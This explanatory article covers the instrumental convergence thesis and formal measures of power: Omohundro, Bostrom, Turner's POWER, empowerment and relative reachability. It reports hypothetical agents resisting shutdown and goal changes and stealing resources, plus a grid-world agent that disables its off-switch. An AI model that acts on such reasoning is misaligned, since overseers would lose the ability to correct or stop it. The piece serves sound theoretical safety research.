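# Instrumental convergence and reachable states: whether limited agents are pushed toward the same subgoals whatever their final goal

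## What does the instrumental convergence thesis claim?

According to the instrumental convergence thesis, a great many agents will pursue the same few subgoals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, because these help achieve so many different goals in so many situations. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions in order to bring something about, whether a person, a company or a computer program. Its final goals are the things it wants for their own sake, and its subgoals, or instrumental goals, are the things it wants because they help it achieve something else. If the thesis is true, someone who knew nothing about an agent's final goals could still predict part of its behaviour. Most of the debate concerns AI, because the thesis is one of the main reasons people give for expecting very capable AI systems to resist human control even if nobody gave them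 a hostile goal.

Buying a plane ticket is an everyday example of a convergent subgoal. The passengers on one flight may be going to a wedding or a trade fair, but all of them bought tickets. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, points out that they did so because they knew a ticket would get them where they wanted to go, not because they especially like buying tickets. The usual AI example is a robot whose goal is to fetch coffee. The robot can't fetch coffee if it is dead, so it has a reason to stay alive even if its designers gave it no interest in survival. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes this example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and notes that almost any other goal could replace fetching coffee.

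### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007) gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper for a 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence. He called the convergent goals "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". His running example is a robot whose only aim is to win chess games against good players. He assumes that the robot is rational in the economist's sense. It has a utility function, which assigns each possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and it picks the action with the highest expected utility (the average of those numbers, weighted by probability).

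Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explains which subgoals the chess robot has reason to pursue. If someone unplugs it, it wins no more games, so it has a reason to prevent that, and nothing in its utility function counts against hurting the person at the plug. If someone changes its goal to include checkers, it will play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. More computing power would improve its play, and money would buy chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. Developing a better search algorithm takes resources once but improves every later game, which gives the robot a reason to redesign itself early.

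*AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference lecture by Omohundro (2009), gives a reason to expect a real machine to be rational in this sense. It describes an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The agent would travel in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by its own standards, and a shrewd opponent could take its money along the way. A machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such flaws. Tarsney adopts the same model of rationality but doubts that arguments about exploitation show that every highly optimised agent must fit it. The drives therefore depend on an assumption about how the agent chooses, as well as on facts about chess and electricity.

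In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) says the reasoning fails for "perverse" goals, such as the goal of turning oneself off, but he thinks few practical systems will have them.

### Bostrom's statement and his list

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its name and the wording that later writers quote. He paired it with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Orthogonality seems to make an unfamiliar mind unpredictable, and instrumental convergence restores some predictability. Bostrom claims that attaining any of several instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents will probably pursue these values.

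He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most adults file a tax return, which averts trouble that would interfere with nearly everything else they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to file taxes.

Bostrom lists five subgoals and attaches conditions to most of them. The first is self-preservation. Many final goals extend into the future, and an agent that still exists then can act to achieve them. So an agent with such goals has an instrumental reason to go on existing, even if it places no value on its own survival.

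Goal preservation, which Bostrom calls "goal-content integrity", rests on similar reasoning. If someone alters an agent's final goals, the agent will stop working toward its present ones, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Bostrom considers goal preservation more fundamental than survival, since a program that can copy itself has little reason to protect any one copy as long as some successor shares its goals. But other reasons can outweigh this one. For example, an agent might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal, and let others verify the change, to get deals that nobody would offer an agent they couldn't trust.

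Cognitive enhancement is on the list because better reasoning and more information tend to produce better decisions. They also take time and effort, so enhancement is not always worthwhile. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with reliable expert advisers may also have little use for more intelligence of its own. Bostrom expects enhancement to be very valuable in one case, where an agent has fairly unbounded goals and could become the first superintelligence, able to shape the future as it prefers.

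Better technology lets an agent turn the same inputs into more of what it values, once it has spent the resources needed to obtain the technology and learn to use it. But which technology counts as better depends on the agent's goals. Handloom weavers who expected mechanised looms to make their skills worthless may have had good instrumental reasons to oppose the looms.

The last item is resources, meaning matter, energy, space and time. With mature technology, an agent could turn these into almost anything, including backup systems and defences. Bostrom argues that even an agent with a modest goal would have a use for more of them. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking that it had made 32, with each check raising its confidence by less than the last. It would stop only if it had something better to do with the resources, or if acquiring them meant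 giving up something it cared about.

### From what would help to what agents will do

Bostrom's formulation contains an inference, from what would help agents to what agents will do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two and adds a stronger claim that arguments about catastrophe need:

- Goal Realization: there are several things that would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of goals and situations.
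- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue such things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of his goals. He pursues it, and hopes to receive his salary every month, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity, partly because most people find the prospect unappealing. The usefulness of money therefore doesn't show how far someone will go to get it, and each stronger claim needs an argument about what else the agent cares about.

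Omohundro's chess robot considers the same crime and robs the bank. The two verdicts are compatible, because many of Thorstad's values count against robbery and nothing in the robot's utility function does. The disagreement is over which of the two a capable AI system would resemble. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also objects that instrumental convergence scenarios tend to picture an agent with one overriding goal, whereas humans and other evolved agents pursue several, often conflicting, depending on context. That is a fair description of people, but having many goals is not enough to prevent the robbery. An agent that cares about chess, checkers and stamp collecting could use stolen money for all three. To refrain, it would need at least one goal that counts against stealing heavily enough to outweigh the gain.

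In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds a different gap in the same inference. Power, technology or resources could be valuable for an agent to have without it being rational for the agent to pursue them. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he won't try to become one, for purely practical reasons. The attempt would probably fail, and it would take time that he values more than the wealth. Similarly, if an AI's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would just delay the milk. Gallow warns that "the agent will be incentivised" can carry either meaning, so a writer may establish the easy claim about value and then assume the harder one about behaviour.

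An obvious reply is that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources so easily that the downsides would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent does not want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is already assuming something about the agent's desires. This seems right for downsides such as the resentment of neighbours, which only some agents would mind. It is less convincing for time and materials, because an agent that uses less of them gives up less of whatever else it wants.

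Arbital's entry adds that a strategy isn't convergent just because it beats doing nothing, since another strategy may serve most goals better. A $20,000 plane ticket would get a traveller to San Francisco, for example, but so would a $400 one. This condition matters more for narrow strategies such as "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", which have many more plausible alternatives than broad ones such as "acquire resources".

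The word "likely" can also mean several things. Tarsney imagines an agent whose final goals are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome, and asks how likely it is to choose the option that a proposed instrumental goal recommends over a single alternative. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose that option as the other, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it is practically certain to. Gallow uses a lower standard, counting an act as convergent if the agent's probability of choosing it from *n* available acts is above 1/*n*. With ten acts available, an act could meet this standard even if the agent usually rejects it.

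Even a strong form of Goal Pursuit would not be enough to imply disaster. Tarsney names two further premises: that developers could not be very confident they had trained the tendency out of a system before releasing it, and that a system with superhuman abilities that valued power would endanger humanity. The arguments for and against Catastrophic Goal Pursuit depend largely on whether an agent that keeps its own options open must take options away from people.

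### States, actions and rewards

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states such claims mathematically using a standard model of choice over time, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of states, actions, and the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next. Those probabilities depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there.

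For example, a robot in a simple MDP has five states: desk, off, corridor, chess club and library. At the desk, it can either switch itself off permanently or go into the corridor. From the corridor, it can go to the club or the library, where it then stays. Every move in this example succeeds, but an MDP could also include a corridor door that jams one time in ten. The reachable set after an action is the set of states that the agent can still get to with positive probability. This set contains only "off" if the robot switches itself off, and the corridor, club and library if it goes into the corridor.

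A policy is a rule that specifies an action for every state, for instance "from the desk go to the corridor, and from the corridor go to the club". A reward function gives each state a number and represents the final goal. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for every step in the club, 0.6 for every step switched off (because this saves electricity) and 0 anywhere else. The robot starts getting reward sooner if it switches off, but it gets more reward per step in the club.

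The better policy depends on the discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. The robot is at the desk at step 0. If it switches off, it earns 0.6 per step from step 1 onward, for a total of 0.6γ + 0.6γ² + … = 0.6γ/(1 − γ). If it heads for the club, it earns nothing in the corridor at step 1 and then 1 per step from step 2 onward, for a total of γ²/(1 − γ).

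| Discount rate | Switch off | Go to the club |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.4 | 8.1 |

The optimal policy is the one with the highest total. It changes when γ passes 0.6, because the robot then gives enough weight to the distant future to leave the desk instead of switching itself off. A different reward function could send the robot to the library or make "off" the best state at any discount rate. Turner and colleagues study optimal policies across many reward functions, and they build two tools to do so: visit distributions, which record how often a policy visits each state, and POWER, which measures how well an agent can pursue many different goals from a given state.

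### Three ways for an agent to be limited

The robot at the desk knows the whole map and always finds the best policy. Real agents fall short of this in different ways, and a writer who calls an agent "bounded" may not make clear which one they mean.

An agent may own too little to reach some states. If the robot's battery runs flat in the corridor, the club is outside its reachable set, however well it plans. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, build this limit into their model by making an agent's available actions depend on the resources it holds. Having few resources can make acquiring more of them attractive, since they open up new actions, but it can also put them out of reach. Bostrom says that agents without easy ways of acquiring or using resources may often find the investment not worth making. Omohundro adds that a very poor system might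 accept payment for letting a marketer modify its goals, so a shortage of resources would lead it to sell the integrity of its goals, which is also a convergent good.

An agent may also reason badly. The robot could have a full battery but fail to work out that the corridor leads to the club. Bostrom expects agents to recognise their instrumental reasons more often as their intelligence increases, which is why he concentrates on superintelligence. According to Arbital's entry, a program will similarly not plan to acquire more computing power unless it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more on better hardware. Omohundro, however, extends his drives to insect hives and bacteria. Bacteria do not plan, so if they protect themselves and gather resources, it must be because evolution kept the ones that did.

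Training can have a similar effect, but it can also hold an agent back. Training changes a robot's policy according to what the robot has done and what reward followed. If the robot has never left the desk, it has never received the club's reward, so training may never lead it to the club, even though the club is two steps away. Arbital's entry gives an example of the opposite effect, in which a system learns to seek computing power without understanding why. Its programmers add hardware, it performs better, and training reinforces whatever behaviour went with the improvement. Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' model leaves out both the learning of values and the training environment. Turner and colleagues present their theory as one about optimal policies and leave extending it to learned policies for future work.

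## How can one measure what an agent can still reach?

The simplest way to measure what a choice leaves open is to count the states the agent can still reach afterwards. Turner (2019) looked at paths through time instead in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, the first version of the work on optimal policies. The later version by Turner and colleagues includes a small environment where the two approaches give different answers, which is also convenient for testing rival measures.

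The agent starts at a state with three exits: left, right and shutdown. One can picture the left and right exits as leading to two rooms, each with a door, an upper spot and a lower spot. Every move succeeds, and no move leads back to the start.

| Where the agent is | Where it can be next |
|---|---|
| Start | Left door, right door, off |
| Left door | Upper left, lower left |
| Upper left | Lower left |
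| Lower left | Lower left, upper left |
| Right door | Upper right, lower right |
| Upper right | Upper right, lower right |
| Lower right | Lower right, upper right |
| Off | Off |

The only difference between the two rooms is that an agent at upper right can stay there indefinitely, while one at upper left must move to lower left at the next step.

### Counting states

Turner and colleagues write REACH(*s*, *a*) for the reachable set after action *a* in state *s*. At the start, the three actions give these sets:

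- REACH(start, left) = {left door, upper left, lower left}
- REACH(start, right) = {right door, upper right, lower right}
- REACH(start, shutdown) = {off}

The count shows that shutdown closes off more than entering either room does. But it gives three states each for left and right, although an agent can rest in both end states in the right room and only one in the left. Suppose the agent's goal rewards each step it spends at the upper spot of its room. It can collect that reward at every step in the right room, but at most every other step in the left. The count misses this difference because a state belongs to REACH if the agent can get there once. In an environment with random moves, the count would also treat a state the agent reaches one time in a million the same as one it reaches every time.

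### Visit distributions

Unlike the reachable set, a visit distribution includes information about time. For a given policy and starting state, it lists the discounted time the agent spends in each state. A visit at step 0 counts as 1, at step 1 as γ, at step 2 as γ², and so on. If the agent goes from the start to the right door and then stays at upper right forever, the entries are 1 for the start, γ for the door and γ² + γ³ + … = γ²/(1 − γ) for upper right. With γ = 0.5, these are 1, 0.5 and 0.5.

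The entries always add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the agent's total discounted time is fixed, and its policy determines how that time is divided among states. A policy's total reward is the sum of each entry multiplied by the reward for that state. *F*(*s*) is the set of all visit distributions available from state *s*.

The set is small because a policy fixes one action for each state. After entering the right room, the agent can follow six patterns of movement. It can stay up, stay down, go up once and then stay down, go down once and then stay up, or alternate between the two spots, beginning at either one. The left room allows four of these because the agent can't rest at upper left, which rules out either staying up throughout or going down once before staying up. Shutdown allows one pattern.

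An agent never needs some of these patterns to get the best reward. One example is alternating in the right room, beginning at the upper spot. With γ = 0.5, the agent spends 1/3 of a unit of discounted time at the upper spot and 1/6 at the lower one, which is the same as mixing two thirds of "stay up" with one third of "stay down". The reward from alternating therefore lies between the rewards from those two patterns, so it can't beat the better one. Turner calls a visit distribution dominated if removing it from the set would not lower the best attainable value for any reward function. He compares this to choosing between chocolate and bananas, where taking half of each is never strictly best once someone has put a value on each.

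*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which uses a similar record of states and actions together, describes the futures an agent can induce as a polytope, a solid with flat faces and sharp corners. Since total reward is linear in the record's entries, some corner always attains the maximum, and a point between corners can at best tie with it.

The corners are in different places in the left room, where the agent can't stay up. Alternating from the upper spot is not dominated there, because it gives the agent as much time at upper left as it can get. That time is 1/3 of a unit, compared with 1/2 at upper right for an agent that stays. Each room therefore has two non-dominated visit distributions, so counting them gives another tie. Matching each left state with its counterpart on the right does distinguish the rooms, because every pattern in the left room then has a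 partner in the right room, but staying at upper right has no partner on the left. Turner and colleagues' theorems about which actions are best for most goals depend on matchings of this kind.

A simpler description is enough for an agent that cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Multiplying a visit distribution by 1 − γ makes its entries add up to 1. As γ approaches 1, the start and the doors drop out of the distribution, leaving the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call this a recurrent state distribution. It generalises the idea of a cycle that the agent settles into. An agent in the left room can spend all its time at lower left or split its time equally between the two spots. In the right room it can also spend all its time at upper right, which makes the equal split dominated. A shut-down agent spends all its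 time off.

### POWER

Neither a set of states nor a set of visit distributions gives a figure for how good a position is. The obvious way to get one is to choose a reward function at random, work out the best total the agent could obtain from the state in question, and average the result over many random reward functions. Turner and colleagues start from this average, but make two corrections to it. The average includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can no longer affect, so they subtract it. The average also grows without limit as γ approaches 1, simply because more and more steps count, so they multiply what remains by (1 − γ)/γ. The result is

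POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [best total from *s* − reward at *s*].

An agent that is off and gets reward *r* in that state can collect a total of at most *r*/(1 − γ). Subtracting *r* leaves *r*γ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives *r* again. POWER is therefore on the scale of a reward per step, whatever the discount rate.

Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. A shut-down agent has only one draw, so its POWER is the average draw, 1/2. An agent at the right door can go to whichever spot has the higher reward and stay there. The higher of two draws averages 2/3, so its POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate.

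The left door takes a little more work. Half the time the lower spot has the higher reward. The agent then goes there and stays, and earns 2/3 per step on average. In the other half of cases, the upper spot has the higher reward and the best the agent can do is alternate, beginning at the top. It gets the higher reward at the first step, the lower one at the second, and so on, which gives a weighted average of (higher + γ × lower)/(1 + γ). The lower of two draws averages 1/3, so this comes to (2/3 + γ/3)/(1 + γ). The average of the two cases is

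POWER(left door, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

The lower left spot has the same POWER as the left door, since it leads to the same two spots.

| Discount rate | Off | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Approaching 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The difference between the rooms matters little to a very short-sighted agent, because it can step onto either spot next and cares little about what happens after that. The difference matters more as the agent gives more weight to later steps on which it would have liked to stay put.

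Having to wait also lowers POWER. An agent at upper left has only one possible next state, so for one step it has no more control than a shut-down agent. Turner's formula for such a delay gives it a POWER of (1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × POWER(lower left), which is about 0.56 at γ = 0.5. But more options later can make up for a wait. In another of Turner's examples, one agent can choose between two permanent states now, and another has to wait a step but can then choose among three. The agent that waits has more POWER if γ is above 2/3.

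The average over reward functions can be interpreted in more than one way. Thorstad describes the distribution over reward functions as the agent's credences, or degrees of belief, about its rewards. On that reading, POWER fits an agent that will learn its rewards before it has to choose. An agent that never learned them would expect 1/2 per step from every pattern in every room, because all the draws have the same average, so extra options would be worth nothing to it. This problem does not arise if POWER is read as an average over many agents that each know their own goal.

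Tarsney doubts that any single number is enough. On Tarsney's definition, an agent is in a more powerful position if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes). This ranks two positions when one set contains the other. It does not rank the left door against the right door, because they lead to different states and neither set contains the other. One could force a ranking by averaging the highest probability the agent can give to each possible group of outcomes. But Tarsney also wants the number to predict which position an agent with random goals would probably choose, and holds that power is incomplete in this sense. POWER does rank the two doors, but it requires someone to choose a distribution of rewards.

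A more practical limitation is that POWER uses the best policy for each reward function, even if the agent couldn't find it. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that anyone with an entry form has the power to win. They therefore define a variant that uses the policy the agent would actually follow for each reward function.

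They illustrate the variant with an agent that can go to either of two junctions. From one, it can easily reach two end states. The other leads to three, but two of these each require one specific action, out of more actions than anyone could try. With uniform random rewards, an agent that knows everything has a POWER of 3/4 at the junction with three end states and 2/3 at the other. An agent that hasn't discovered the two rare actions has a POWER of only 1/2 at the junction with three end states, so the other junction ranks higher. A position with many reachable states can therefore still have low POWER for an agent that reasons or explores badly.

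### Empowerment

Researchers in artificial life had a way to measure an agent's open options well before the theory of POWER. They wanted to know how an animal or robot could tell good situations from bad ones without calculating how each affects its survival. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) gives the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed a measure of this kind of preparedness and summarized the resulting advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

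One measure, empowerment, treats an agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the signal received. An agent's *n*-step empowerment is the greatest amount of information, in bits, that its choice of *n* consecutive actions could carry into its sensor reading at the end. In information theory, this is a channel capacity, meaning the mutual information between the actions and the reading, maximised over all ways of choosing the actions.

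Salge and colleagues show that in a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in *n* steps. Each action sequence leads to exactly one reading, so no information is lost, and the information is greatest when the agent makes all the reachable readings equally likely. An agent that can bring about either of two results has 1 bit of empowerment, and one that can bring about any of four has 2.

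Klyubin and colleagues calculated empowerment for an agent on an endless square grid that can move to any of the four neighbouring cells or stay put. In *n* steps it can reach 2*n*² + 2*n* + 1 cells, so in five steps it can reach 61 cells and its empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.93 bits. When they added a box that the agent can't move, empowerment fell slightly near the box, because it blocks some paths. When the agent can push the box, empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits, which corresponds to roughly 220 distinguishable combinations of final positions for the agent and the box. This gain disappears if the agent can't see the box.

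That dependence on the senses was deliberate. In the companion paper *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) consider counting actions instead, but reject this because many actions may have the same result. They judge whether two results are the same by what the agent itself can perceive. For example, turning a page with the left hand or the right leaves the same page open, but the reader feels a different hand move. REACH, by contrast, refers to states of the world, whether or not the agent could tell them apart.

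An agent that is shut down has only one possible future, so its empowerment is 0 bits, just as an animal has no empowerment once a predator has eaten it. But empowerment is the same in the two rooms, even if the agent perceives every state. From either door, and for any number of steps, the agent can end at the upper or the lower spot, which gives two states and 1 bit in both rooms. The calculation counts only final states, so it doesn't reflect that an agent in the left room may have to spend the earlier steps in the wrong place.

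Turner and colleagues object to empowerment for a similar reason. It depends only on the state at a single moment, which someone has to pick, whereas a discount rate gives weight to every moment. In one of their examples, empowerment changes with whether the horizon *n* is even or odd, so it never settles down as *n* grows. They suggest measuring how much information actions can carry into the whole path instead of its endpoint. By that measure, an agent that takes three steps from the right door has eight possible paths, or 3 bits, while one that takes three steps from the left door has only five, or about 2.3 bits.

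But a path can be different without being any more useful. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment over whole paths with a measure based on how likely a person would be to attain each goal on a list if they pursued it. They prove that the two measures can diverge widely. An AI assistant that tries to maximise a person's empowerment may choose an interface that gives the person enormous influence over details irrelevant to their goals, instead of one through which they could attain every goal on the list. Someone who can arrange a thousand coloured lights in any pattern has a great deal of empowerment, but this does little to help them leave the building. In simulations of random environments, the two measures were correlated but agreed on which state was best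 only about half the time.

POWER is closer to the goal-based measure because it scores a path by the reward it brings, and dominated paths add nothing to the score. But it still gives every state its own random reward, so it counts differences in the lights even though nobody cares about them.

### Relative reachability

POWER and empowerment score each position separately. Another approach measures what an agent has lost compared with another position it might have been in. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* to stop AI systems from causing needless damage. A robot told to carry a box across a room should not break a vase on the way, but its designers can't list every object it should leave intact. Their method instead subtracts a penalty from the robot's reward whenever its actions put states out of reach.

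An earlier form of the penalty depended on whether the agent could get back to one particular state, such as the one it started from. This makes every irreversible act equally bad. Breaking one vase already makes it impossible to return, so breaking a hundred costs nothing extra. Krakovna and colleagues instead go through all the states. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is 1 if the agent is already there, and otherwise shrinks with the number of steps the agent needs (or, without discounting, is the highest probability of ever getting there). Relative reachability then compares the agent's current state with a baseline state:

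penalty = average over all states *y* of max(reachability of *y* from the baseline − reachability of *y* from the current state, 0).

The max means that only losses count. The agent gets no credit for making other states easier to reach.

Relative reachability tracks which states are lost, while empowerment tracks only how many remain. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that replaces one object on a conveyor belt with another and destroys the first. The number of reachable states and the agent's empowerment could both stay the same, but relative reachability would register the loss. POWER has the same limitation as empowerment, since swapping one room for an identical one would leave it unchanged.

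The penalty depends on the baseline. The environment with the two rooms has eight states, and one can work out the undiscounted penalty for each of the three exits by counting the states lost. If the baseline is the start, from which all eight states are reachable, an agent at the left door has lost five: the start, "off" and the three states on the right. If the baseline is "off", the same agent has lost only one state, because a shut-down agent can reach only "off".

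| Exit taken | Baseline: the start | Baseline: off | Baseline: left door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 5/8 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Right | 5/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Shutdown | 7/8 | 0 | 3/8 |

Shutdown is the most destructive option by one standard and completely harmless by another, even though the environment is the same across the columns. If the baseline were the agent's starting policy, and that policy were to go left, going left would score no loss and going right would score the same loss as shutting down. The table also shows that relative reachability, like a plain count, can't distinguish the two rooms when both comparisons start from a neutral point, because it measures whether the agent can get to a state, not whether it can stay there.

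Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in small grid environments, using agents that learned by trial and error. In one environment, the agent has to walk to a goal square while a conveyor belt carries sushi to a person who will eat it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so when the baseline was the starting state, the agent had a reason to prevent it and took the sushi off the belt. On a scale from 0 for the undesired behaviour to 1 for the desired behaviour, this agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

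That problem went away when the agent was compared with a world in which it had done nothing since the start, because the person eats the sushi in that world too. But this comparison caused trouble in a second environment, where the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off the belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks if the agent does nothing, so saving it counted as a deviation. Under discounted relative reachability, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

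The third baseline, stepwise inaction, starts from the previous step and compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that one step. The agent is therefore penalized only once for each change and has no reason to undo it later. Some actions, like putting a vase on a moving belt, do their damage after a delay, so the calculation also has to simulate what would happen later in both cases. Relative reachability with this baseline produced the desired behaviour in both conveyor-belt environments and in a third, where the agent had to push a box aside without trapping it in a corner.

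In another test, the agent could disable a switch to avoid being turned off before it reached its goal. With the do-nothing baseline, the agent disabled the switch under some versions of the penalty that counted only losses, but not under versions that counted any change. The agent is shut down in that baseline, so staying on increases what it can reach, and a penalty on losses doesn't count that increase. However, penalizing gains as well also discourages changes that people would welcome.

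Even "doing nothing" can be hard to define. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and spilling coffee in the car would add no penalty when compared with a crash. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline such as following the road, but admit that it is difficult to specify one without referring to the task. Later work still leaves the choice to the designer. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses a related penalty, attainable utility preservation, which replaces the list of states with a set of reward functions and measures how much an action changes the best value attainable under each one. Its definition still requires one action to be chosen as the baseline.

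A measure can depend on the agent's own policy in another way. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) drops the maximum from the definition of empowerment and calculates the information carried by the actions an agent actually takes, averaged over the states it encounters. An agent that always does the same thing in a given state would score zero there, even if it could do many others. Since a language model's policy depends on its prompt, rewriting the prompt could change the score even if the outside world stayed the same.

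*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* models a person who receives messages from an adviser, and measures power both with a baseline and without one. The adviser's power is how far it can move the outcome away from the person's default, so calculating it requires specifying what the person would have done otherwise. The person's power is the value they can guarantee themselves whatever messages the adviser sends. This measure needs no baseline, but it assumes the adviser sends the messages that are worst for the person.

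The starting policy can affect how one scores a change. It can also affect which futures an agent can reach if the agent changes only through training, like the robot that never left its desk, but not if the agent can adopt any policy immediately.

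## Are choices that keep more futures reachable best for most goals?

Turner and colleagues proved that, for agents that can adopt any policy immediately, choices that keep more futures reachable are best for most goals in a precise but fairly weak sense. Their result compares two choices where the first leaves open everything the second does, except that the states have different names. For any goal, among all the variants that assign the same rewards to the states in a different order, at least as many favour the first choice as favour the second. The result needs no assumption about which goals are likely, but it only applies when the options match exactly, and it allows for a tie.

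### Copies, orbits and votes

The environment with two rooms and a shutdown exit meets this condition. Swapping the names of each left state and its counterpart on the right turns every visit distribution on the left into one on the right, so Turner and colleagues say that the right-hand set contains a copy of the left-hand set. The relabelling may only swap states in pairs and leave the rest unchanged, so doing it twice restores the original names. The left-hand set doesn't contain a copy of the right-hand set, because staying at upper right has no counterpart on the left.

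The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that assign the same rewards to the states in some order. Thorstad gives an example of three reward functions from the same orbit in this environment. Under the first, an agent gets 3 when it is off, 2 at either spot in the left room, 1 at either spot in the right room and 0 elsewhere. If it cares enough about the distant future, it shuts down. The second function swaps the rewards for "off" and a spot in the right room, so the agent goes right to collect the 3. The third instead swaps the rewards for "off" and upper left, so the agent goes left and alternates between 3 and 2, which is better than the 2 per step it would now get for being off.

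"For most goals" refers to a count within each orbit, which Turner and colleagues compare to a vote. A reward function counts for right if going right is optimal and going left is not, and for left if the reverse is true. It counts for neither if both are optimal or neither is. Right is best for most goals, in this sense, if at least as many reward functions count for right as for left in every orbit.

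The smallest orbits show how weak this can be. Suppose the agent maximises its average reward per step over the long run, so only where it settles matters. Its goal gives a reward of 1 in one state and 0 in the other seven, so the orbit has eight goals, one for each state. Two of them favour going right: those that reward upper right and lower right. Two favour going left, including the one that rewards upper left, because the agent can be there every other step, which is better than never. The other four favour neither direction, so left and right are tied.

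If the goal rewards two states instead of one, the orbit has 28 members. Going right is better for 11 of these goals, going left is better for 8, and the two are equally good for the other 9. Right is therefore better for a modest majority of the 19 goals for which the direction matters, but for fewer than half of all 28.

### Why the larger set of options can't lose

The proof pairs each goal that votes for left with a different goal that votes for right. It does this by exchanging the rewards of each left state and its counterpart. Here is an example for an agent that maximises average reward, where being off is worth 0.6 per step:

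| | Lower left | Upper left | Lower right | Upper right | Best on the left | Best on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original goal | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| After the exchange | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.9 |

The agent originally goes left and stays at the lower spot. After the exchange it goes right and stays at the lower spot there. This works for any goal that votes for left:

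- The best the agent can do on the right after the exchange is at least as good as the best it could do on the left before, because every pattern of movement on the left has a partner on the right.
- The best on the left before the exchange was better than the best on the right, since the goal voted for left.
- The best on the right before the exchange was at least as good as the best on the left is now, again because every left pattern has a partner on the right.

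After the exchange, right is therefore better than left. It is also at least as good as shutting down, because the exchange doesn't change the reward for being off. A second exchange would restore the original goal, so two different goals can't have the same partner. Right must therefore be best for at least as many goals as left is.

In the orbit with 28 members, the exchange pairs all eight votes for left with votes for right, leaving three votes for right without a partner. One of these comes from the goal that rewards upper left and upper right. The exchange doesn't change that goal, but the agent can stay at upper right and earn 1 per step, while on the left it would earn only 1/2. Right gets the extra votes because the right room has an additional place to stay.

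### More options, more POWER

Turner and colleagues use this argument for two propositions that hold at every discount rate. The first is about POWER, which depends on the chosen distribution of reward functions. For example, if the only possible goal is to be off, the "off" state has the most POWER. The argument therefore now counts whole distributions, and each member of the orbit is formed by reassigning the rewards in every reward function in the same way.

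According to proposition 6.6, if the visit distributions from state *s* contain a copy of the non-dominated ones from state *s′*, then *s* has at least as much POWER as *s′* for most distributions over reward functions. If *s* also has a non-dominated visit distribution with no counterpart at *s′*, then it is false that *s′* has at least as much POWER as *s* for most distributions over reward functions. For example, of the lower spots in the two rooms, only the one on the right lets the agent move up and stay there.

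If the rewards in all the states are independent draws from the same distribution, reassigning them among the states leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The orbit therefore has only one member, and that member can't favor the smaller set. This is why the right door had more POWER than the left door at every discount rate under uniform random rewards.

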